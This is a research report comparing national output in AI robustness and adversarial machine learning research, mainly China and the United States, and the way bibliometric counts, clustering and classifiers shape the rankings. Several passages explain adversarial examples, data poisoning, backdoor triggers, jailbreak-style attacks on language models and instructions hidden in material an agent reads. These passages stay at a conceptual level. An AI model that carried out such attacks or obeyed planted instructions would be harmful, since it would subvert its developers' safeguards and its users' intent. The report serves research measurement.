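# Which countries lead in AI robustness research, and how China's adversarial robustness work grew

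## What robustness research is and how papers are credited to countries

AI safety research aims to find and prevent unintended behaviour in AI systems. Robustness, one of its subtopics, concerns systems that usually work but fail when someone attacks them or when conditions differ from those in training. Universities and companies in China and the United States publish more on such attacks than those in any other country, but which of the two ranks first depends on how the research is labelled. In the Research Almanac, a database of research output by subject and country from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), China ranks first in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them, while the United States ranks first in AI safety. This is odd because ETO counts research on adversarial inputs as AI safety research.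 Researchers in the two countries may work on different things, or the difference may come from the counting. Telling which requires knowing what each label covers, how papers are credited to countries, and how analysts find the papers.

### Robustness and its neighbours

AI safety has no official definition. In the Georgetown study *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) use the term only for technical research, leaving out legal, political and social work. ETO's definition is wider. It covers research on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with few harmful side effects, which includes work on biased systems, user training and some governance. It leaves out research that only makes models more accurate or efficient, although accuracy matters to safety. ETO says the definition is deliberately broad and warns that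 people with a narrower idea of safety may have different research in mind.

Toner and Acharya look at three subtopics, which recur in most comparisons between countries:

- **Robustness.** A few small stickers on a stop sign can lead a vision system to classify it as a speed limit sign. Robustness researchers look for such failures, try to prevent them, or build tools to show that a system will hold up under stated assumptions.
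- **Interpretability** is research that tries to explain what happens inside a model. Anyone with access can open up a neural network, but what they find is millions or billions of numbers. An early example is a method by Zeiler and Fergus (2014) for visualising what the inner layers of an image classifier respond to.
- **Reward learning.** Developers ordinarily give a system a fixed objective, such as accuracy in labelling pictures. That works where the measure tracks what they want, and goes wrong where it does not. In reward learning the system learns its objective from people instead, as when developers train a language model on human feedback so that it follows instructions.

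Robustness research covers both deliberate attacks and accidental failures. Adversarial robustness is the part that deals with attacks. An attacker can alter the input to a finished model so that the model gets it wrong; researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. An attacker who can reach the training data can corrupt it so that the model learns the wrong thing, which is called data poisoning. An attacker can also plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. An accidental failure can occur when the input is "out of distribution", meaning outside the range of the training data. For example, a system trained on photographs of dry roads may misread the same signs under snow.

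The distinction between adversarial and other robustness research affects country counts because the two kinds of work differ in volume. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, nearly all peer-reviewed, and sorted the risks they address into eight types. Noise and outliers in the data were the largest type, and adversarial attacks were the sixth largest. Toner and Acharya, who studied groups of papers that cite one another, found that adversarial examples dominated robustness research. These results need not conflict, since the two teams searched different sources and defined their categories differently. But a country could lead in adversarial robustness without leading in robustness as a whole, and most published country counts cover adversarial robustness.

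### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They started with images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would make it assign a wrong label of their choosing, while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they approximated it. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an altered version that looked almost the same to a person but that the network misclassified. In one set of pictures, which included a school bus and a white dog, the network labelled every altered version "ostrich".

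Surprisingly, the same altered images often fooled other networks. In experiments on handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples against one network and tested them on others with a different design. Error rates ranged from 2 percent to 87 percent, depending on the pair. Examples made against one small network caused a second one to fail on about 20 percent of images, while somewhat larger random noise caused the second network no errors. Some examples also fooled networks trained on entirely separate images, which is evidence against the explanation that each network had merely picked up quirks from its own training set.

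Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a different explanation, which needs only simple arithmetic. (Citation lists often date the two papers 2014 and 2015, the years of their formal publication.) Take a linear model, one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Shift every input by a small amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where its weight is negative. Every shift then pushes the score the same way. If there are *n* inputs and the weights have average size *m*, the score rises by

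ε × *m* × *n*.

If a model has 1,000 inputs with weights of average size 0.1, shifting each input by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0. Suppose the model labels a picture "stop sign" whenever the score is above zero, and a picture scores 0.4. The shifts bring the score to −0.6, so the label changes even though no input moved by more than 0.01.

If the direction of each shift is random, most of the shifts cancel, and the score typically moves by only about 0.03 (0.01 × 0.1 × the square root of 1,000, if all the weights have the same size). The gap between the worst direction and a random one widens with the number of inputs. For a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels, which has 120,000 inputs, the score moves by 120 in the worst direction and typically by about 0.35 in a random one. A system may therefore tolerate a lot of accidental noise and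 still be vulnerable to an opponent who picks the direction.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that modern networks are linear enough for this to apply, because their designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. A method based on this argument found adversarial examples with little computation. One network misclassified 89.4 percent of the digits the method altered. The shifts were large, a quarter of the brightness range, though people could still read the digits. When the team added such examples to the training of the same kind of network, its error rate on them fell to 17.9 percent. Training on random noise instead left the error rate between 86 and 90 percent, about what the arithmetic would lead one to expect.

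The linear explanation is less secure for real networks than for linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test of the explanation's basic assumption, that a network behaves as a linear function near a given image. The test divided the network's behaviour into stretches within which it is exactly linear, and found many such stretches between an image and its adversarial version. The directions that the quick method picks crossed more of them than random directions did, the opposite of what the explanation suggests. One might reply that a function made of many short linear pieces can still slope roughly the same way throughout, and that Goodfellow and colleagues needed no more than that. Either way, the worked example holds for linear models, and adversarial training did reduce errors. It is still unsettled why deep networks in particular are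 so easy to fool.

Researchers soon extended this work from images to speech recognition and text. Language models then gave attackers more to aim for than the wrong label an image classifier can return. An attacker can make a language model produce text that its developers trained it to refuse, or make an agent, a model that can use tools and take actions, do something its user never asked for. *The State of AI Safety in China*, a survey by the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI (2024), lists Chinese papers on how commercial chatbots handle doctored images, on backdoors in shopping agents and on attacks against groups of agents working together. The survey covers only frontier AI safety, meaning safety research on the most capable general-purpose models and on dangerous specialised ones, so it excludes the many papers on small image classifiers.

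*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by type of learning method, by stage in a system's life, and by what the attacker wants, knows and can do. According to NIST, the final version has a restructured section on attacks against generative AI, the models that produce text, images and the like. In July 2026, a statement of research priorities from a meeting in Singapore (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) included defences against instructions hidden in the material that an agent reads. These are still inputs that somebody has altered on purpose, but a paper on them may share hardly any vocabulary with a paper on altered images that a model mistakes for ostriches, which makes it hard to count both.

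### One Chinese term for safety and security

English speakers in the field distinguish AI safety from AI security. Concordia AI's explanation is roughly that safety means protecting people from broad harm that AI systems might cause, through accidents or misuse, while security means protecting AI systems from attack. The Chinese term 人工智能安全 covers both, because 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence" and 安全 (*anquan*) can mean safety or security depending on context.

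Translators handle this in different ways. Where the sense is unclear, Concordia AI writes "AI safety/security". The newsletter ChinAI does the same in its translation of a Chinese research institute's report, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Another newsletter, *AI Safety in China #23*, uses "safety/security oversight" to translate one aim of the AI article that China added to its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. Official English names sometimes give only one sense. The China AI Safety and Development Association, for example, has 安全 in its Chinese name. It launched in February 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

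Adversarial robustness belongs to both security and safety. A defence against adversarial examples protects a system from attack, which makes it security, and keeps a deployed system from doing harm, which makes it safety. Concordia AI lists the robustness of frontier systems to attack among the topics that belong to both. Chinese has one word that covers both, but an author writing an English abstract has to choose. Translation may therefore account for some of the Almanac's divided ranking, if Chinese papers were left out of the safety count because they used the word "security". Nothing in ETO's definition of AI safety suggests that it accounts for much, since the definition explicitly includes adversarial inputs and a paper could qualify without using the word "safety".

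### How a paper gets a country

The Almanac counts an article for a country if it lists at least one author who was affiliated with an organisation there at the time, according to ETO's *Documentation*. Birth and citizenship don't matter. The 2013 paper lists Ian Goodfellow at the University of Montreal and his co-authors at Google, New York University and Facebook, so it counts for both Canada and the United States. The 2014 paper lists all three authors, including Goodfellow, at Google, so it doesn't count for Canada. The column notes on ETO's *Adversarial machine learning* page mention missing information about "author nationality", but the columns count articles by the location of the authors' organisations.

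"Chinese research" in such a count therefore means research from organisations in China. A paper by a Chinese scientist at a Californian university counts towards the American total. Companies are harder to place. Concordia AI left ByteDance's research team off a map of Chinese safety groups because the relevant researchers worked in the United States, but it listed the Asian research arm of Microsoft, an American company, as a key group. Databases may also record Hong Kong separately from the rest of China, which can cause confusion.

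When a paper has authors in several countries, whole counting gives each country one paper, while fractional counting divides a single credit among them. A paper with one author each in China, Singapore and the United States would count as one paper for each country under whole counting and a third of a paper for each under fractional counting. If it had three authors in China instead of one, splitting the credit by author would give China three fifths and the other two countries a fifth each, while whole counting would still give each country one paper.

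The choice affects each country's share of papers. Suppose a field has only four papers: this three-author paper, two written entirely in Beijing, and one written entirely in California.

| Country | Whole counting | Fractional counting |
|---|---|---|
| China | 3 papers, 75% | 2⅓ papers, 58% |
| United States | 2 papers, 50% | 1⅓ papers, 33% |
| Singapore | 1 paper, 25% | ⅓ paper, 8% |
| Sum of shares | 150% | 100% |

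Whole counting gives every country with foreign co-authors a higher total than fractional counting does, and Singapore's total rises by the largest proportion. It can also reverse a ranking. If one country has 12 papers, each written half at home and half abroad, and another has 10 purely domestic papers, the first leads 12 to 10 under whole counting but trails 6 to 10 under fractional counting.

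ETO uses whole counting, so its national shares overlap, and adding them up would count some papers more than once. This distorts the comparison between China and the United States less than might be expected. A paper written jointly by authors in only those two countries adds one to each total under whole counting, or half to each if the credit is split evenly, so the gap between the totals is the same either way. Only papers with partners in third countries, or uneven splits of credit, can change the gap.

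ETO's *Documentation* for the Merged Academic Corpus, the collection of over 280 million articles behind the Almanac, lists no country for 28 percent of distinct organisations. The share of papers affected is different, since one large university may produce thousands of papers and a small institute only two. Articles with no known country still count towards the world total, which slightly lowers every country's share. The Almanac also leaves out articles with neither an English title nor an English abstract, so it misses some Chinese work, and ETO advises particular care with its figures on China for that reason.

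### How analysts find the papers

All of this requires a set of papers on the right subject, and the simplest way to collect one is to search for keywords. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for AI papers with words beginning in "safe", "robust" or "align", which gave 2,666 results, and added 117 by following citations. After reading titles, abstracts and then whole papers, they kept 383, about one in seven. Keyword searches return irrelevant papers because people in many fields use "robust" for different things. They also miss relevant papers because, as ETO's *New features* points out, an analyst may not think of an important term, and researchers change their vocabulary over time.

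A trained classifier avoids the need to guess every search term. People label a sample of papers by hand, and a statistical model learns to label the rest as they would. *Identifying AI Research*, from CSET, the Georgetown centre to which ETO belongs, recommends this method for finding AI papers in English and keyword search for text in Chinese. For AI safety, ETO staff labelled 2,806 articles. Colleagues independently labelled 256 of them again, and the two sets of labels agreed in 75 percent of cases. In tests, about 73 percent of the articles the classifier marked as AI safety had the same label from people, and it found about 80 percent of the articles that people had labelled as AI safety. Analysts have recently begun to use language models instead. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used one to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from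 2019 to 2026 by its title and abstract, and counted 2,328 of them, or 4.2 percent, as safety papers.

The Almanac uses a classifier to identify AI safety papers, but for most academic subjects ETO scores how similar an article's text is to Wikipedia articles on the subject. ETO doesn't describe a purpose-built classifier for adversarial machine learning, so the Almanac presumably identifies those papers through similar scoring. If so, its count for adversarial machine learning is not a subset of its AI safety count, and a paper on adversarial examples may appear in one, both or neither.

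Toner and Acharya used a third method, based on research clusters, which are groups of papers linked by citations to one another. They used keywords only to pick out promising clusters, then read titles and abstracts to check that enough of each cluster was about safety. This method can include a paper that uses none of the expected words, as long as it cites and is cited by other papers in the cluster. It also includes some papers that have nothing to do with safety, and it misses safety papers whose citations link them to another part of machine learning.

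## The 2022 Georgetown study of three safety subtopics

In February 2022 Toner and Acharya reported that the United States led in robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Chinese output in robustness grew fast between 2018 and 2020 but stayed well below the American level, whereas ETO's page on adversarial machine learning now ranks China first. The 2022 counts run to about 2020, so they serve as a baseline for later work. Their quality as a baseline depends on which papers were included in the two analysts' final eight research clusters.

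### From keywords to eight clusters

The clusters came from the Map of Science, CSET's chart of the world's research literature. Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) describe how CSET made it in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*. They started with about 55 million articles and 1.4 billion citation links. An algorithm grouped the articles to maximise modularity, which measures how much denser the links inside groups are than they would be under random grouping. The team dissolved every group of fewer than 50 articles and moved those articles to the remaining groups they had the most links with. That left 126,915 clusters holding 104.9 million articles.

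These clusters are narrower than most topics. A review article usually covers one coherent subject, so Rahkovsky and colleagues checked how many of the works cited in reviews were in the same cluster as the review. In test runs, only about 24 percent were. Research on a topic as broad as robustness is therefore probably spread across many clusters, and an analyst who picks a few will miss some of it.

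Toner and Acharya picked theirs in four steps:

1. They drew up keywords for each subtopic from three overviews of AI safety and the papers cited there, leaving out terms too broad to be useful in a search.
2. They listed the clusters in which at least 5 percent of papers contained a keyword and at least half of the papers were about AI. There were 42.
3. They read the titles of 20 to 30 recent papers in each cluster and dropped those on other matters, such as spelling correction or electronic health records. Thirteen remained.
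4. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the 13, estimated what share of the cluster was relevant, and dropped any cluster below 40 percent. Eight remained, with 15,197 papers.

The 5 percent threshold is deliberately low, but the requirement that half of a cluster's papers be about AI is stricter and excluded a cluster on the risks and future of AI. That cluster contains *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Amodei and colleagues turned general worries about AI into technical problems for researchers. According to CSET's *Creating a Map of Science and Measuring the Role of AI*, English and Chinese papers were also labeled as AI by different methods, so a borderline paper's label could depend on its language.

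| Subtopic | Main content of the cluster | Papers | Judged relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, almost exclusively | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoors, with some cybersecurity | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verification, with some adversarial examples | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Methods for explaining models, especially neural networks | 3,521 | 86% |
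| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from and work with people | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring objectives from behaviour, feedback or demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots and giving them feedback | 435 | 62% or 59% |

Each percentage has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Where two percentages are listed, the higher is from the study's main text and the lower is from its appendix. The two figures for the cluster of 1,352 papers differ by 25 points, which is too much for sampling error, since two separate samples with this margin would seldom differ by more than about 14 points. The analysts may have changed what they counted as relevant. They call the inclusion of learning from demonstrations, where a robot watches a person do something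 and tries to copy it, a borderline decision. Both figures are above the 40 percent threshold, so the choice of clusters doesn't change, but using the appendix figures lowers the estimated number of relevant reward-learning papers from about 2,900 to about 2,550.

The boundaries of robustness research were much easier to draw. All three shortlisted robustness clusters passed the last step, while five of the seven interpretability clusters were dropped. The analysts estimated that those five held roughly 530 relevant papers, compared with about 4,200 in the two they kept.

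### Why adversarial examples dominate the robustness clusters

The three robustness clusters contain 6,154 papers, of which about 5,640 are relevant if the sampled percentages are right. Three quarters of these are in a cluster devoted almost entirely to adversarial examples, and the other two clusters also include some papers on adversarial examples.

One reason is that this research has a common starting point. The two most cited works in the robustness clusters are early papers by Szegedy and colleagues and by Goodfellow and colleagues, and the Goodfellow paper alone had more than 6,000 citations by the time of the study. When thousands of papers cite the same two works and each other, a clustering method based on citations will group them together.

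The keywords may also have contributed. Apart from spelling variants, Toner and Acharya searched for eight robustness terms, and three of them ("adversarial example", "adversarial learning" and "machine learning security") refer to attacks. The others include "safe exploration", "safety margin" and "graceful degradation". They left out "distributional shift", a standard name for conditions that differ from those in training, because researchers use it across many areas of machine learning. That is a fair reason, but the remaining terms cover deliberate attacks better than unfamiliar conditions.

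A later search at the same centre suggests that the keywords were not the main reason attack research stood out. Toney and Probasco (2023), in *Who Cares About Trust?*, used 13 terms from a NIST framework, including "robustness", "safety", "security" and "privacy" but not "adversarial". They found 18 clusters in which at least a quarter of the papers used one of the terms. These include the closest matches to all three of the 2022 robustness clusters. They labelled six of the 18 "adversarial attacks", and three of those concern attempts to fool face or iris recognition.

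Toney and Probasco also found AI papers with the word "robustness" in 8,758 clusters, compared with 1,802 for "explainability" and 958 for "fairness". Many researchers probably mention robustness as a strength of a method they built for something else, such as reading medical scans. Their papers cite other work on medical scans, so they don't form a cluster of robustness research. Both searches looked for clusters with a high concentration of relevant papers, so both would miss this work. Some research on unfamiliar conditions does form clusters, however. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists the detection of out-of-distribution inputs among the themes of notable safety clusters in a later version of the map.

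Adversarial examples seem to dominate the part of robustness research that forms its own field. It is doubtful that they dominate robustness research as a whole, especially since Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who reviewed papers individually, found more work on noise and outliers than on attacks.

Toner and Acharya wondered whether the emphasis on adversarial examples was healthy. They offered a hypothesis for others to explore, that the topic's perceived prestige might have led researchers to neglect related problems. They couldn't have settled the question with their own data, because a count of papers doesn't show what researchers would otherwise have worked on, and their method was bad at finding the problems most likely to have been neglected. Better evidence would come from tracking individual researchers to see whether those who took up adversarial examples after 2017 had left other robustness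 work.

### How the regions compare

The study gives yearly output only as lines on charts, so the comparison must rely on the analysts' descriptions of them. The charts show the United States and China separately and put most other countries into groups. One group is the European Union, another is Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and a third is Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A second-place ranking for the EU therefore reflects the combined output of all its members.

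In robustness, the clusters held almost no papers before 2014. Output began to rise slowly around 2015 and much faster around 2017. American and Chinese researchers both published rapidly growing numbers of papers between 2018 and 2020, when the Americans were still clearly ahead. In a summary of May 2022, Acharya found the Chinese growth particularly interesting and asked whether Chinese researchers think of these areas in the same terms as their Western counterparts. Acharya also left open what started the growth of the whole field, which might have been the founding papers or events such as the Asilomar conference on AI. High citation counts can't settle this, because researchers cite a well-known paper whether or not it drew them to the subject.

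Interpretability research grew quickly in the same years, but the countries ranked differently. The United States led, with the EU a close second and China much further behind. Toner and Acharya tentatively connect the EU's position with European privacy law. Adding the relevant papers from the five discarded clusters would enlarge the subtopic by about an eighth, which is probably too little to close China's gap unless a large share of those papers came from China.

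Reward learning had a longer history than the other two subtopics and grew less sharply. The EU again ranked second, although its output had grown little in recent years. China's output rose significantly between 2015 and 2019, putting it third. This ranking is a weaker guide to AI safety research than the other two. All three clusters are in human-robot interaction research, and their most cited work is a 2009 survey by Argall and colleagues of robots that learn from demonstrations. Toner and Acharya concede that the subtopic fits awkwardly under "AI safety", since much of the work has other goals, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. Because the charts include every paper in a cluster, relevant or not, China's third place may largely reflect its robotics research.

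Other Georgetown counts also put the United States ahead overall. Using a classifier instead of clusters, ETO found that 40 percent of AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022 had American authors and 12 percent had Chinese authors. ETO's *Exploring trustworthy AI research with the Map of Science, part 2* again found the United States and China in front in the 18 clusters from the 2023 search, with at least one European country among the top three in 13 of them. Neither analysis breaks its results down by the three subtopics, so the contrast between China's strength in robustness and its weakness in interpretability is based, at this date, only on the 2022 clusters.

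### Missing papers and redrawn clusters

The eight clusters left out a good deal of safety research. Toner and Acharya compared the 15,197 papers in those clusters with the 1.9 million in all clusters where most papers are about AI, and inferred that safety may be less than 1 percent of AI research. ETO later put the share at 2 percent. ETO's broader definition explains part of the difference, but some must come from papers on the three subtopics that are in other clusters. The analysts suggest, for example, that some reward-learning papers may be grouped with ordinary work on deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error.

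Omissions would distort the comparison between countries only if they affected some countries more than others, as missing Chinese-language papers would. As an informal check, Toner and Acharya translated their keywords into Chinese and searched for more clusters with a high proportion of matches, but found none. They inferred that Chinese researchers either publish on these topics in English or cite enough English-language work for their papers to be placed in the same clusters.

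This is only partly reassuring, because the check could find only papers already on the map, and a paper needs a recorded citation link to get there. In the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large Chinese-language database, Rahkovsky and colleagues could match only about half of the references to works in other languages, compared with about three quarters of the references in Web of Science, one of the main international databases. A Chinese paper on adversarial examples whose references to English papers went unmatched could end up in the wrong cluster or in none. However, among papers with a known country, 84 percent of those from China made it into clusters, slightly more than the 80 percent of those from the United States. Missing links therefore probably caused no more than a modest undercount of China's papers, at least among those whose authors' location CSET knew.

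CSET did not know the country for many papers. Rahkovsky and colleagues had none for 40.6 million of their 104.9 million clustered papers, or 39 percent. The proportion may be quite different in a young computing field, and Toner and Acharya don't report it for their clusters. If American and Chinese papers lacked a country about equally often, the American lead in robustness would remain. A much higher rate among Chinese papers could shrink that lead, but the amount can't be estimated without the figures.

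Readers also can't update the charts just by looking up the same clusters, because CSET redrew the map in August 2021, after the analysts had chosen their clusters but before they published. CSET's *Locating AI Research in the Map of Science* says the update linked more data to the clusters and used a more stable method. The old clusters disappeared, and Toner and Acharya could only give the most similar new one for each. Instability had been a problem because the algorithm has a random element and can put the same article in different clusters on different runs. ETO, which now maintains the map, deals with this by running the algorithm five times and ignoring any citation between two papers that land together in fewer than three runs.

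ETO recalculated the clusters again in 2023. In December 2025 it changed the method, and it now groups articles by similar titles and abstracts as well as citations. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* warns that the nearly 92,000 new clusters do not correspond one to one with the old ones. An analyst could repeat the four steps on the current map. If China then came out ahead in robustness, the reason might be that Chinese researchers had published more since 2020, or that the new clusters included papers that the old ones left out.

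## Which countries publish most on adversarial machine learning

ETO's *Research Almanac* has more recent figures than the 2022 clusters. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, also from ETO, lists adversarial machine learning as one of eleven new subjects in the current edition, which covers 2019 to 2024. ETO last updated the Almanac site on 11 August 2026.

### Articles and citations

ETO ranks the ten countries with the most articles as follows. The last column divides each country's highly cited articles by all its articles.

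| Country | Articles | World share | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Highly cited articles | Highly cited, % of own articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | 27% | 105% | 25.9 | 1,084 | 12% |
| United States | 6,064 | 18% | −9% | 43.3 | 854 | 14% |
| India | 3,848 | 12% | 395% | 11.7 | 181 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 1,405 | 4% | 23% | 35.0 | 218 | 16% |
| Australia | 1,013 | 3% | 89% | 39.8 | 201 | 20% |
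| South Korea | 930 | 3% | 64% | 25.5 | 102 | 11% |
| Germany | 905 | 3% | −13% | 30.6 | 136 | 15% |
| Canada | 867 | 3% | 42% | 26.7 | 110 | 13% |
| Japan | 710 | 2% | 12% | 20.7 | 102 or fewer | 14% or less |
| Singapore | 641 | 2% | 119% | 44.9 | 139 | 22% |

Japan has only upper limits because it is outside ETO's top ten for highly cited articles, where the tenth country has 102.

China published almost 50% more articles than the United States. India's position is changing fastest. If each country's output changed by a constant number of articles each year, India's rose from about 215 in 2019 to about 1,070 in 2024, while American output fell from about 1,060 to about 960. That would put India ahead of the United States in 2024, although it is a distant third over the whole period.

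China also leads in highly cited articles, but by less: it has 27 percent more than the United States, compared with 48 percent more articles overall. The shares in ETO's tables imply a world total of roughly 33,000 articles, about 3,300 of them highly cited, so ETO evidently counts the most cited tenth of articles on the subject as highly cited. A country with average results would have about 10 percent of its articles in that group. China and the United States are both above this level and only two percentage points apart, while India is well below it.

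Countries with much smaller output have the highest rates of highly cited articles. Saudi Arabia, which isn't in the table, has 132 highly cited articles out of at most 641, so its rate is above 20 percent, close to those of Singapore and Australia. Foreign co-authors may explain some of this, because papers with authors in several countries tend to attract more citations. Fractional counting would therefore probably lower these rates.

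American articles average 43.3 citations each, compared with 25.9 for Chinese articles. Multiplying these averages by the number of articles gives about 263,000 citations for the United States and 233,000 for China, so the United States leads in total citations despite publishing a third fewer articles.

Most of this advantage comes from a small number of highly cited American articles. These average 226 citations each, compared with 129 for highly cited Chinese articles. Outside the top tenth, the averages are about 13 for the United States and 12 for China. If the highly cited American articles had also averaged 129, the overall American average would be about 30 instead of 43.

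Age accounts for some of the difference too. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that tracks research in critical technologies, warns that citation counts are comparable only between papers of similar age, because older papers have had more time to be cited. Chinese output grew during the period and American output didn't, so the Chinese articles are newer on average, by about half a year if output changed evenly from year to year. This lowers their citations somewhat but probably doesn't explain the gap. ETO selects highly cited articles separately for each year, which removes most of the age effect, and it counts 14 percent of American articles as highly cited, compared with 12 percent of Chinese ones.

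### Universities and companies

Nine of the ten organisations with the most articles are Chinese, and the other is Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. ETO's list of organisations with the most highly cited articles also has nine Chinese organisations and Nanyang.

| Organisation | Articles | Highly cited articles | Highly cited, % of own articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 545 | 88 | 16% |
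| Tsinghua University | 384 | 89 | 23% |
| University of Chinese Academy of Sciences | 355 | 49 | 14% |
| Zhejiang University | 341 | 67 | 20% |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | 285 | 47 or fewer | 16% or less |
| Nanyang Technological University | 282 | 71 | 25% |
| Xidian University | 227 | 48 | 21% |
| University of Electronic Science and Technology of China | 219 | 47 or fewer | 21% or less |
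| Peking University | 218 | 47 | 22% |
| Wuhan University | 204 | 50 | 25% |

Huazhong University of Science and Technology, with 49 highly cited articles, and Peng Cheng Laboratory, with 48, complete the second list.

The best Chinese universities have rates well above the American average of 14 percent, but this compares a few leading institutions with a whole country, so it does not show that American universities do worse. A fairer comparison would be between Tsinghua's 23 percent and the figure for Berkeley or Stanford, but neither is on the lists. The lists show only that no American university has more than 204 articles, about 3 percent of the national total, so American research on the subject must be spread across many organisations.

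Two of the top three organisations, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, also overlap. The university is the Academy's own graduate school, so its students and supervisors often list both organisations. ETO counts an article once for every organisation on it, so a single paper can add to both totals. The Academy is also a large network of institutes listed under one name, whereas the campuses of an American university system such as California's usually appear separately.

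Companies are more evenly divided. The ten with the most articles are:

- five American: Microsoft (140 articles), IBM (120), a company that is probably Google (109), Amazon (50) and Nvidia (32);
- five Chinese: Tencent (128), Alibaba (125), Baidu (52), Huawei (44) and State Grid (36).

The third American company is probably Google, which ETO lists among the leading corporate publishers on autonomy and on AI in medicine. The five American companies have 451 articles in total and the five Chinese companies have 385, counting joint papers more than once. Microsoft's lead over Tencent is too small to mean much, especially since ETO doesn't link parts of an organisation to their parent. For example, articles from "Google Research" and "Google Cloud Services" may count towards different organisations.

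State Grid, which runs most of China's electricity network, has a practical interest in attacks on the systems that control its equipment. It has 86 articles on ETO's *AI + cybersecurity* page, more than Alibaba or Tencent. Its inclusion here shows that a count of adversarial machine learning research can include a lot besides the study of image classifiers.

### How an article enters the count

Gelles and Dunham (2024), in *Multi-Label Field Classification for Scientific Documents using Expert and Crowd-sourced Knowledge*, describe how ETO's comparison with Wikipedia works. They took the English Wikipedia text for each subject, added the titles and abstracts of the academic works it cites, and turned the result into a vector, a list of 250 numbers that represents its content. They did the same for each research article. For an article with vector *a* and a subject with vector *s*, the score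 is the cosine of the angle between them:

(*a* · *s*) / (|*a*| × |*s*|).

The score is higher when the two texts use related language. The method needs no labeled training examples, so it can cover more than a thousand subjects with little effort.

ETO usually counts an article towards a subject if that subject is among the article's three highest-scoring ones, which it calls a liberal standard. Whether a paper counts therefore depends on its scores for other subjects too. For example, a paper that scores 0.60 for adversarial machine learning counts if only two subjects score higher, but a paper that scores 0.70 doesn't count if it scores higher still for language models, AI safety and natural language processing, even though it is closer to adversarial machine learning than the first paper. In *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) similarly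 warn that two articles with different top subjects may not be equally relevant to those subjects.

The narrow subject closest to an article may still have little to do with it, so Gelles and Dunham assigned a narrow subject only if the broader field above it also ranked near the top. ETO lists adversarial machine learning under artificial intelligence, so a qualifying article would need computer science among its two closest-matching disciplines and artificial intelligence among its three closest-matching fields. This should exclude a law article about adversarial trials. It may also exclude some work on evading malware detectors, if the text mostly resembles research on networks and computer security.

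The method did only moderately well in tests. Gelles and Dunham took papers from 55 journals and conferences, each devoted to a single topic, and checked whether the expected subject was among the method's top five for each paper. It was for 56.4 percent of papers, or 81.1 percent when they accepted closely related subjects such as "fairness" for "algorithmic bias". On language research labelled by other people, 60 percent of the method's labels were correct, and it found 60 percent of the correct labels. Gelles and Dunham report no separate result for adversarial machine learning.

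One likely source of error is papers on generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN is a pair of networks trained against each other, in which one produces fake images, for example, and the other tries to tell them from real ones. "Adversarial" here refers to this contest during training, not an attack on a finished system, and most GAN papers aren't about robustness. But they share vocabulary with papers that are, and Goodfellow helped found both lines of work. ETO doesn't say whether it separates them.

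The count probably includes some GAN papers. Nvidia's 32 articles average 239 citations, the most of any company in the top ten, and in this area Nvidia is best known for GANs that generate realistic faces. Those GAN papers may explain the high average, but one or two famous papers of any kind could also produce it.

The Almanac's total of roughly 33,000 articles for six years also seems high. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who studies attacks on machine learning, kept a list of preprints on adversarial examples that reached 13,697 entries by September 2025, less than half the Almanac's total. Researchers at Waseda University trained a classifier on the list to find later papers and had added 2,806 by September 2026, about 240 a month. Much of the difference between Carlini's list and the Almanac's total is legitimate, since the list covers only one preprint server and the Almanac's subject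 should also include data poisoning and other attacks. The rest could still include thousands of articles on other subjects.

Such errors could account for China's lead of 2,920 articles only if they were much more common in Chinese work than in American work. If every American article belonged in the count, about a third of the Chinese ones would have to be irrelevant for the two countries to be level. If 30 percent of the American articles were irrelevant, 53 percent of the Chinese ones would have to be. Errors that uneven are possible if Chinese researchers wrote far more GAN papers than American researchers did. China's lead in highly cited articles is easier to overturn. It would disappear if 21 percent of the Chinese articles in that group were irrelevant and none of the American ones were.

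### Articles missing from the count

ETO's data also omits some Chinese work because ETO, like many other organisations outside China, has lost some of its access to journals published only in China. Adding the missing work would increase China's lead in articles, but it might lower the share of China's articles that are highly cited, since articles in Chinese have fewer potential readers abroad.

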